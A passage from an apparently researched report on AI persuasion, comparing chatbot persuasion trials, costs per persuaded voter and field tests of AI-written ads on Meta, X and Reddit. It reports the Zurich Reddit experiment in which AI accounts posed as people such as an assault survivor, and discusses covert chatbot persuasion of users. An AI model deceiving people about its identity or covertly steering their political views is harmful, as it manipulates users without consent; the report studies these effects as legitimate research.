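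Predictions from text alone are less reliable. In a preregistered test on 200 short videos, Jung and An found that training a model on audience behaviour improved its predictions of likes per view by 20 percentage points over simply asking it. For watch time, no model that used only text did much better than chance.

Response per viewer may be more closely related to reach on these feeds than it was on Twitter, because the ranking algorithm can use early responses to select a video's next viewers. Reach still depends on who sees the video first and what else competes for their attention. None of these studies forecasts a video's total views from its content alone and tests the forecasts on later uploads. The available data therefore cannot show whether TikTok-style feeds have made reach more predictable before posting or only made an account's followers less useful for predicting it.

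## Persuasion trials and the step from effect to reach

Even a perfect forecast of reach would not show how a message affects the people who see it. Persuasion trials measure that effect, and since 2025 researchers have run very large ones with most of the leading chatbots. In the most recent trials, a single conversation changed people's stated views more than a political advertisement did. But it is uncertain how many people would have such a conversation if researchers did not pay them.

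### How a trial works

Researchers usually recruit people through an online panel such as Prolific, which pays its members to take part in studies. Each participant rates their agreement with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a chatbot that argues for one side, or to a control group that does something unrelated, such as chatting about a non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' final ratings is the effect of the conversation. Some researchers contact the participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

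A 10-point effect on such a scale is a shift in average agreement, which can happen without anyone changing sides. If everyone rated a policy at 20 and then moved to 30, the average would rise by 10 points, but the policy would have no new supporters. Other researchers count how many people support the policy before and after, so a 10-point effect in their studies means ten more supporters per hundred people. Multiplying that increase by reach gives a number of people persuaded, which can't be calculated from an average shift in agreement.

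### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In 2025, the journal *Science* published three of the largest trials. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 9 points towards the side it argued for.

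The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what increased the effect:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word text | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to provide information, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
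| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

Where training and instructions made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

None of these changes doubled the effect, whereas two posts can easily differ in reach by a factor of a thousand. Conversation with a chatbot, the most persuasive format, also spreads less easily than a 200-word text, because people can reshare the text but each new person has to start their own conversation.

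Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Nature*, 2025). Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that in the American trial, with more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, reports that the chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy rather than personality and when they gave specific evidence. They were better at winning over opponents than at mobilising people who already supported the candidate.

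Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The models moved participants 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, they did no better than coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, which suggests that much of the models' advantage comes from how much information they can deliver.

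Telling a model to rely on information may not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same information instructions as the *Science* trials and found no overall increase in persuasion. The instructions made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive, but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 points to 11. A developer that tests a model with one set of instructions may therefore underestimate how persuasive it could be with another.

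### How long the effect lasts

Part of the effect survives for at least a month, but much less of it remains after most of a year:

| Trial | Effect right after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o conversations | about 9 points | 36% to 42% of it after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, voters in three countries | about 4 to 10 points | about a third of it after one month |
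| Chen and colleagues, support for an immigration policy | about 13 points | about 5 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, newer models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| The same study, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |

The persistence makes it unlikely that participants were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear. Because the effect decays, it matters when a message reaches people as well as how many it reaches. Based on the figures for the newer models, reaching about 150,000 people just before a vote would shift as much opinion in total as reaching a million people up to ten months earlier. Repeated conversations might slow the decay, but these trials did not test that.

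### From attitudes to actions

Political campaigns want people to vote, donate or sign something, and a post spreads only if people share it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured such actions directly by having chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form.

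In the first experiment, people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than people who had talked with one about a neutral topic. In the second, which used different persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. Participants also gave more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

In both experiments, the effect of conversations on support for a petition was only weakly correlated with their effect on signing it. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, but there are too few combinations to rule out a moderate relationship. For the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55.

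Other results in the study make it more plausible that attitudes and actions really do differ. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A chatbot can therefore gain many signatures by prompting sympathisers to act, without changing many minds.

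Trials that measure only attitudes might therefore misrank messages for a campaign that needs people to act. They might also predict sharing poorly, although the researchers did not measure sharing. Like signing, sharing is a quick public act, and it may come mainly from people who already agree.

The choice of strategy also mattered less for signing than for attitudes. The least effective of the eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 points, and the most effective, which combined all the others, raised it by 23.7. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to using AI in this way may be getting people to engage at all, rather than finding the right technique.

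The immediate effect on donations was similarly large. In the study with debaters and canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with an AI model gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is easier than changing one's vote, so the results may not extend to harder decisions.

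### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues tried to add exposure to the results of such trials by calculating what it would cost to persuade one voter, including the cost of reaching people who would not be persuaded. Their calculation follows the two steps of receiving a message and accepting it:

*cost per persuaded voter = cost of exposing one person ÷ effect per exposed person*

They first measured acceptance in two survey experiments of about 5,200 people each. In the first, participants either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for immigrants without legal status or watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy. The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three policies.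 The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisements, and slightly less persuasive on one of the two measures.

To estimate the cost of exposure, the researchers recruited people for chatbot conversations in three ways. They assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in the survey (5 percentage points) and that running the model cost about five cents per conversation.

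| How people were reached | Cost per person exposed | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Payment through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

For example, the first Meta campaign cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Adding five cents per conversation for the model gives $3.68, and dividing by 0.05 gives $74 per persuaded voter. The conversation count includes anyone who sent the chatbot at least one message. In the second campaign, 102 people did so, and 73 of them sent at least two. Counting only those 73 raises that campaign's cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $74.

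The $100 for advertising depends on much more pessimistic assumptions. The researchers assumed that a YouTube advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect outside the survey, the lowest of their twelve experts' estimates. They also used the price that campaign practitioners had reported, $50 per thousand views, although Google's own data gave $2.70 to $8.10. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The next table shows how the costs change if the two keep other shares:

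| Share of the survey effect that remains | YouTube advertisement | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |
| 60% (most optimistic expert) | $1.70 | $80 to $123 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| 1% (most pessimistic expert) | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |

Chen and colleagues' comparison uses the bottom row for the advertisement and the top row for the chatbot. If the advertisement keeps 14% of its effect, as the median expert expected, it costs $7 per persuaded voter, which is less than the chatbot costs in any row. Even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, it is cheaper only if the advertisement keeps less than about 1.4% to 2.1% of its own, depending on how the campaign recruits people.

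The chatbot will probably keep a larger share, because people can look away from an advertisement, while someone typing replies must be paying at least some attention. But advertising can still be more cost-effective with a smaller share, since exposing someone to a conversation costs about 50 to 70 times as much as showing them an advertisement. The researchers also compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta, so the true effect on Meta users may be smaller than 5 points.

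At a 5-point effect, each dollar spent on getting a conversation adds $20 to the cost of a persuaded voter. The chatbot breaks even with advertising at $5 per conversation if advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, and at 36 cents if advertising costs $7. If the person is already using the chatbot, the only cost is running the model, and the cost per persuaded voter falls to about $1.

Better models change the result less. In later trials by Chen and colleagues, chatbots using 2025 models raised support for the same immigration policy by 20 points on average, against 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. If the same proportion of the effect lasts as in the earlier study, the cost falls from $48–$74 to $31–$47. That saving is useful for a campaign, but the cost is still well above $7.

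A low cost per voter also has little value if the campaign soon runs out of people to reach. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters. If 130 million American adults saw the paid Meta advertisement and responded at the same rate as in the test, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. That rate may have been unusually high because a university ran the advertisement. A month of YouTube advertising could reach an estimated 42 million people and persuade 21,000 if the advertisement kept 1% of its effect, or about 290,000 if it kept 14%.

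Calling any of these people a "persuaded voter" overstates the result, because the surveys measured support for a policy, not vote choice. Someone can support cheaper tuition for immigrants and still vote for a candidate who opposes it.

### The dispute over voluntary exposure

Several researchers doubt that persuasive chatbots will have much influence on elections, because people have to choose to talk with them. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay called current concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence". In an opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon pointed out that the researchers in the *Science* trials had paid people to talk with the models. He argued that outside a trial, political messages compete for scarce attention, and people tend to avoid or discount information they disagree with. In *AI is a worryingly-good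 persuader. But don't panic, yet* (September 2026), he still held that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than persuasion in a trial.

Ben Tappin, a lead author on the *Science* trials, and his colleagues raised a similar concern about their own results. They noted that long, information-dense conversations may be the most persuasive and also the hardest to bring about in the real world, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. The typical conversation in the later study with debaters lasted 14 minutes.

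The recruitment figures suggest that starting a conversation is a bigger obstacle than continuing one. Only 1.2% of the people who saw the paid Meta advertisement messaged the chatbot, but 72% of those who messaged it did so again. People in the *Science* trials also continued well beyond the minimum. Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may not protect those who talk with it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, participants warned of the AI's intention still lowered their belief by 9.1 points, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. The warning might have made people less willing to start the conversation if they had been free to refuse.

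Hause Lin, who led the *Nature* study, is more worried. In a policy brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, he argues that chatbots can persuade millions of voters at once at low cost, far beyond the capacity of any human campaign. He is right about capacity, since a campaign with enough computing power can hold as many conversations as people want. But Simon's objection that few people may want one still applies.

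People already talk with chatbots for other reasons. About half of American adults use them, and about 42% of those users search for information with them (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). A company that wanted to influence its users, or an outsider who gained control of its system, would not need to advertise to get people to talk with the chatbot. The cost per persuaded voter then falls to about $1, provided that the effect is the same.

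Reach through a chatbot is also much easier to forecast than the reach of a post, because it does not depend on reshares or another company's ranking algorithm. The developer knows how many people use the product and can estimate how often they raise a given topic. Chance differences between users largely cancel out over millions of conversations.

However, the effect seems to be far smaller when the persuasion is hidden in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while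 the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-answer question, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. His experiment is the most direct test of the argument about existing users, and it is strong evidence against assuming that they would respond like trial participants. The effect of hidden persuasion is an average over everyone in the group, including people who seldom or never mentioned the policy, so it reflects both how often the argument came up and how well it worked.

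A small effect can still change many people's answers when the audience is large. If 130 million adults used such a chatbot and 1% of them changed their answer, that would be 1.3 million people, over twenty times the 57,000 persuaded voters in the projection for the Meta advertisement. But this assumes that every major chatbot pushes in the same direction, that all users start with the opposing view, and that the effect really is 1 point. If Kalla's groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect itself. Adjusting for people's earlier views would make the estimate more precise, but it would be unwise to forecast an effect by multiplying such a small figure by a country's population.

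Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms experimented with AI texting to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). A campaign with a list of phone numbers knows roughly how many people will receive its first message but not how many will reply. A conversation that begins with an unwanted text may also be less persuasive than one a trial participant has agreed to have.

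Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. This lack of evidence would be surprising if a chatbot could persuade a fifth of the electorate. It is weaker evidence against effects of about 1 point, which would be hard to distinguish from everything else that changes opinion during a campaign.

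### Developers' own evaluations

AI companies have also tested how persuasive their models are. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for political persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticise this rating because it rested mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive the model's messages were. Such judgements rarely correlate with how much a message changes attitudes, so the rating could have been much too high or much too low.

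Anthropic's 2024 tests did measure a change in attitude. Participants stated how far they supported a claim, such as that colleges should not pay salaries to student athletes, then read an argument written by a person or an AI model and stated their support again. Chen and colleagues found two other problems with the design, either of which could have distorted the comparison between human and AI arguments. Repeat participants were much more common among readers of human-written arguments, and Anthropic compared average persuasiveness across different claims instead of comparing human and AI arguments for the same claim.

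These two tests, like Google's later experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, do not measure reach. A new model could be no more persuasive than its predecessor and still have more influence because twice as many people use it for political questions.

A developer could account for exposure in its evaluation without predicting how well individual posts will do. For its own chatbot, it could multiply the number of users who discuss a political topic by an effect measured in ordinary use, as in Kalla's experiment. For campaigns that use the model elsewhere, it could publish the cost per conversation below which the model persuades people more cheaply than advertising does. Neither calculation covers text that users post on social media.

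## Field trials of AI-written messages

People in a field trial come across the message among everything else on a platform and can ignore it, unlike the paid participants in persuasion trials. Researchers have run field trials of AI-written advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, advertisements on X that people and AI wrote together, and AI-written comments on Reddit.

In all three trials, the researchers paid to reach an audience or chose where to post, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to a message than of how far it spreads unaided. The results can also be used to check whether survey ratings match what happens on a real platform.

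### Personalised ads on Facebook and Instagram

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested whether ads do better when an AI model tailors them to an audience. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to write short ads for 20 articles in *The Guardian*, aimed at women, men, adults aged 18 to 24, or adults aged 55 and over. At first the models personalised the text inconsistently, and sometimes not at all. The researchers identified three strategies in the output and then requested each one by name:

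- Linguistic personalisation changes the tone or addresses the group directly. The ad for older adults began "Fellow adventurers (55+): Ready for a life-changing experience?"
- Conceptual personalisation adds themes that the article does not contain, such as empowerment in an ad for women.
- Contextual personalisation emphasises details from the article that might appeal to the group.

This produced 780 ads, including a version of each ad for a general audience. GPT-4o scored each ad for persuasiveness, relevance to its audience and faithfulness to its article. The researchers used the scores to select ads for a single article, about a long hike across Corsica.

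They then ran a separate test for each group in the United Kingdom, comparing the three personalised versions, the general version and the image with no text. Each version ran for three days on a budget of €20 a day and reached between 482 and 816 people. They measured engagement, the share of people reached who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with the ad.

The researchers also surveyed 800 people through Prolific, 200 per group, and showed them the four versions that had text. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of respondents who said they would be most likely to engage with that version, and the second is the percentage of users who engaged with it on Meta's platforms.

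| Version | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General audience | 37.3, then 21 | 39.8, then 22 | 36.1, then 20 | 14.5, then 19 |
| Linguistic | 14.4, then 27 | 8.5, then 20 | 18.3, then 26 | 27.5, then 14 |
| Conceptual | 15.9, then 26 | 19.4, then 24 | 16.8, then 22 | 28.0, then 20 |
| Contextual | 14.9, then 25 | 20.4, then 21 | 19.3, then 21 | 17.0, then 19 |
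| Image only | –, then 26 | –, then 21 | –, then 24 | –, then 13 |

Women, men and young adults clearly preferred the general version in the survey. On Meta, it had the lowest engagement of all five versions among women and young adults, and the second highest among men. Only the older adults' favourite, the conceptual version, also came first on Meta. Among the four text versions, the survey favourites had an average rank of 2.75 on Meta, slightly worse than the 2.5 expected from picking a version at random for each group.

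Even the correct pick for older adults won only narrowly. Respondents preferred the conceptual version to the linguistic one by half a percentage point, or one respondent in 200, although the conceptual version led by 20% to 14% on Meta. When the researchers asked older adults what people like them would prefer, 37.5% chose the linguistic version, more than chose any other.

El Fraihi and colleagues report that linguistic personalisation significantly reduced engagement among older adults. That result comes from a regression that seems to combine all four tests, so it probably includes older people who saw ads addressed to men or to women. In the test aimed at older adults, the text that addressed them by their age did worse than the other texts but about as well as the image alone. The safest reading is that addressing older people by their age removed the benefit of including text, not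 that it put them off the ad.

The personalised versions did not significantly raise engagement overall, but the test could have missed a useful gain. With about 600 people per version and an engagement rate near 22%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the test would miss a true difference of five points almost half the time. The trial also used only one ad per strategy for each group, so a strategy could have seemed ineffective because its ad was poorly worded.

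GPT-4o's scores predicted engagement no better than the survey did. The highest-scoring ad did not get the most engagement in any of the four groups, and the correlation between scores and engagement within groups was about −0.03. The researchers had already discarded the low-scoring ads, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

Meta's A/B testing tool makes the mismatch hard to interpret. The tool divides the audience at random, but Meta's algorithm then chooses who within each group sees the ad, so the general and linguistic versions may have gone to different kinds of people. El Fraihi and colleagues therefore do not treat the differences as effects of the text alone. The survey may have misjudged the ads, or Meta's algorithm may have found a more receptive audience for some of them. Survey respondents also compared four ads side by side, whereas each Meta user saw one. Whatever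 the reason, the survey was a poor guide to how the ads would perform on Meta.

### How wording changes who sees an ad

On Meta, the text of an ad helps determine its audience. The platform runs an auction for each opportunity to show an ad, based on the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and an estimate of how likely the user is to engage. Since that estimate depends partly on the text, two ads with the same settings can reach different people.

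El Fraihi and colleagues tested this by removing all targeting by age, gender and interests. They ran 30 identical copies of each personalised ad for 12 hours, with a budget of €10 per copy. They did the same with the image alone. The table gives the median percentage of the audience that belonged to the intended group.

| Intended group | Image only | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
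| Women | 37.4 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Men | 62.7 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| Aged 18–24 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Aged 55 and over | 14.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.7 |

Linguistic wording for women and contextual wording for young adults each shifted the audience about 8 points toward the intended group. For older adults, the linguistic and conceptual versions shifted it about 6 points away from them. These two ads reached more people in total than the image did, but multiplying the median share by total reach suggests that they reached about a quarter fewer older people. The researchers believe that Meta's system did not associate the article with older users and that the added cues narrowed the audience further.

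The test did not include the general version, so some of each shift may come from having any text. The presence of text cannot explain the whole effect on gender, because the linguistic ads for men and for women both had text and their audiences differed by almost 10 points. The significance tests also treat each user as independent. If delivery varied among the 30 copies of an ad, the results are less certain than they appear.

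An advertiser can tell Meta to show an ad to older people, as the researchers did in their engagement tests. An ad's wording has more influence on who sees it when the advertiser leaves that choice to the platform. Meta's automated audience option, for example, treats an advertiser's stated preferences as suggestions. A laboratory test with a fixed panel of readers cannot detect this influence, because the researchers decide who reads each version.

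The delivery test also shows that paid reach is much easier to forecast than unpaid reach. For the same money, the image alone reached 3,748 people and the text ads reached between 4,430 and 5,635. The best result was only 1.5 times the worst, a far smaller spread than among unpaid posts. An advertiser who knows the budget and the going price can roughly estimate how many people will see an ad.

### Ads on X

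In a larger trial, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make ads with either another person or an AI agent. The agent, based on GPT-4o, could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many ads as it could for a think tank's annual report, and the teams produced 11,024 in total.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales for the quality of the text, the appeal of the image and how likely they would be to click. Ads from human–AI teams scored about 0.3 points higher for text and 0.1 points lower for images. The raters said they were equally likely to click on ads from either kind of team. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) also reports a near tie in a survey with different ads, where people chose ads written by a language model 51.14% of the time and ads written by people 48.86%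 of the time.

Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the ads on X in January and February 2025. They drew the ads from ten bands of predicted clicks to include both weak and strong ones. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which analyses ads from the same trial, reports that 1,152 came from human–AI teams. The ads appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks, a rate of about 0.15%.

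Ads from human–AI teams had a click rate about 1% lower than the others, well within the margin of error (about 6% lower to 4% higher). This was consistent with the human raters' judgments. Ju and Aral had also asked a smaller version of GPT-4o to rate the ads. It rated ads from human–AI teams significantly more clickable, but the results on X did not support this. Its ratings may have been biased towards text written by a closely related model.

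Ratings of individual ads were much less useful. Each extra point for text quality was associated with a click rate about 3.5% higher, while image quality had no detectable relationship with click rate. The average ad got about four clicks, so an ad whose text was rated two points above average would be expected to get about a quarter of a click more. Chance matters far more, because an ad expected to get four clicks will get between two and six about 80% of the time.

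A publisher could therefore have relied on the raters to choose between AI-assisted and human teams, but would have gained very little from them when choosing between two particular ads. Twitter forecasts were likewise good for groups of accounts but poor for single posts.

Ads from human–AI teams were also more similar in wording. If posts from an AI-run campaign are similar too, they may succeed or fail together more often than posts by many different writers, which would make the campaign's total reach harder to forecast. Ju and Aral did not test this.

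As on Meta, the platform's algorithm chose who saw each ad. Ju and Aral limited the problem by giving each group of five ads its own set of postal areas, but their results still reflect both an ad's appeal and the platform's choice of audience. Every team also included a human, so the trial does not show how ads written entirely by AI would have done.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award it a "delta". Deltas therefore provide a public record of persuasion among people who do not know they are being studied.

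The extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how the researchers randomly assigned posts to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the author's probable age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had inferred from the author's posting history. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

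For each post, the models wrote 16 replies, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the winner, usually within about half an hour.

| Source of comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Rank among all users | Rank among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% | 99th percentile | 98th percentile |
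| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% | 98th percentile | 96th percentile |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5% to 14% | 88th percentile | 75th percentile |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

The ranks compare the AI comments with those of users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. "Experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

Laboratory trials had given conflicting results on the benefit of personalisation. An earlier study of online debates found a significant benefit, while the large *Science* trials found almost none. The Reddit result is closer to that of the *Science* trials, though its confidence intervals allow for a difference of several points in either direction. Training a model on past winners roughly halved the success rate on Reddit, although it had greatly improved predictions of headline clicks.

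The gap between AI and human comments is harder to interpret, because nobody assigned the human comments at random. People chose which posts to answer and presumably did not write 16 drafts. The AI comments also tended to be posted early, although the researchers report that the advantage remained after they adjusted for timing. The results cover fewer than half of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, because they excluded 583 that had since disappeared.

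The experiment provides little evidence about reach. The researchers chose the forum and filtered the posts, and everyone who posted there had asked for counterarguments. A reply in such a thread is almost certain to reach the one person it is meant to persuade. The only sign of a wider audience is the accounts' comment karma, a score based on votes from other users, which passed 10,000. That averages roughly nine points per post they answered, but a few comments could have been popular while hundreds of others went almost unread.

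The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the forum's members learned of it only in April 2025, when the moderators made it public. The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and broken the forum's rules on AI content. Some of the accounts had posed as people with relevant experiences, including a survivor of sexual assault. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish the study. The extended abstract therefore remains the main source for the results.

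### How well pre-tests forecast political ads

Political campaigns have tested human-made ads on survey panels for years, which provides a baseline for judging tests of AI-written messages. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every such test that American campaigns ran through Swayable, a testing company, in 2018 and 2020. The tests covered 617 ads in 146 experiments, with more than 500,000 respondents.

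| Election | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, races below president | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The standard deviation is about half the average effect, so ads that are 50% better than average are not unusual. The researchers could rarely identify these ads from features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts, and what worked in one election often failed in the next. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* quotes another study, by Broockman and others, in which political practitioners and laypeople were "barely better than chance" at predicting persuasive effects. Grow Progress has an interest in this finding because it promotes message testing.

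A survey experiment might identify the best ad even if neither features nor experts can. Hewitt and colleagues simulated the benefit of testing ads this way for a Senate campaign, using an estimate that television advertising gains one vote per $200. Testing would add about 15,000 votes to the 25,000 that a campaign with $5 million would gain without it, and about 1,600 to the 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million would gain.

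These gains depend on the assumption that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion outside the survey. Suppose ad A moves respondents by 3 points and ad B by 2. If each keeps a tenth of its effect in the field, A still works 50% better. But if people tend to skip A, so that it keeps only a twentieth while B keeps a tenth, B becomes the better ad. Hewitt and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this assumption. They cite reviews in which laboratory and field results generally agreed, and their own reanalysis of other studies found that ads with larger effects tended to do better again when retested six months later. Those retests were also surveys, so they show that survey results are consistent over time but don't show whether they predict votes.

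Field trials of human-made ads have mostly measured whether a campaign works at all. In *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned Florida postal areas to receive one of two Democratic-leaning ads on Facebook and Instagram, or neither, before the 2018 election. The ads had 1.1 million views of at least three seconds. The researchers estimated that the ads changed the Democratic vote share by −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85.

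The Florida estimate cannot be compared directly with that year's much larger average survey effect of 2.3 points, because the survey effect applies to people who watch an ad, while the Florida estimate covers everyone who voted in an area. Viewers watched the ads to the end only about 118,000 times, and the targeted areas had about 823,000 voters. Even if every full view came from a different voter and had the full survey effect, the average change would have been about 0.3 points. The trial could not detect a change that small, so its result cannot show whether survey tests exaggerate the effects of ads.

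Much heavier exposure also had modest effects. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of $8.9 million in digital ads that a left-leaning organisation ran against Donald Trump in five states in 2020. Voters whom the platform could identify saw an average of 754 ads over eight months. The estimated average effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points (standard error 0.12). The ads seem to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump.

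Aggarwal and colleagues could not observe whom people voted for, so the trial does not directly test forecasts of persuasion. They suggest that survey experiments may overstate effects because participants pay more attention than they otherwise would, may give the answers they think the researchers want, and are often surveyed before the effect fades. The campaign reached fewer people than planned because Facebook could match only 60% of the intended audience to user accounts.

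### Forecasts and field results compared

The studies use different kinds of forecast, and few allow a full comparison. In the table, "ranking" means identifying which messages would do better, and "size" means predicting how large the response would be.

| Field trial | Source of the forecast | Was the ranking right? | Was the size right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ads (El Fraihi and colleagues) | Survey of 800 people | Best ad in one group out of four | Survey gave only preferences |
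| Meta ads | GPT-4o's scores | Best ad in none of the four groups | Scores did not predict rates |
| X ads (Ju and Aral) | Human ratings | Yes for types of team, barely for single ads | Ratings did not predict rates |
| X ads | AI ratings | No, they favoured human–AI teams | Ratings did not predict rates |
| Reddit comments (*Can AI Change Your View?*) | Earlier laboratory trials | Mixed forecasts; the largest trials were right that personalisation adds little | Not comparable |
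| Florida ads (Coppock and colleagues) | Average survey effect of other ads | Not tested | Trial too imprecise to tell |
| Anti-Trump ads (Aggarwal and colleagues) | None for turnout | Not tested | Not tested |

None of these studies used a pre-test to predict an actual click or engagement rate and then checked the prediction. The comparisons of rankings are also limited, because the Meta trial tested ads for one article and the X trial ads for one report. They are enough to show that a survey favourite does not reliably win on a platform, but not to estimate how often it loses.

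The main obstacle to a better test is the number of people it would need. At the click rate on X, detecting a 10% difference between two ads would take about 1.2 million impressions per ad by the usual statistical standards. At the trial's average price per click, this would cost around $12,000 per ad, so comparing 100 ads would cost over a million dollars. Campaigns and platforms already show some ads this often. Without buying new advertising, they could match those ads' results to earlier survey tests of the same ads and measure how well the tests predicted them.

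## How far AI-generated content has spread on platforms

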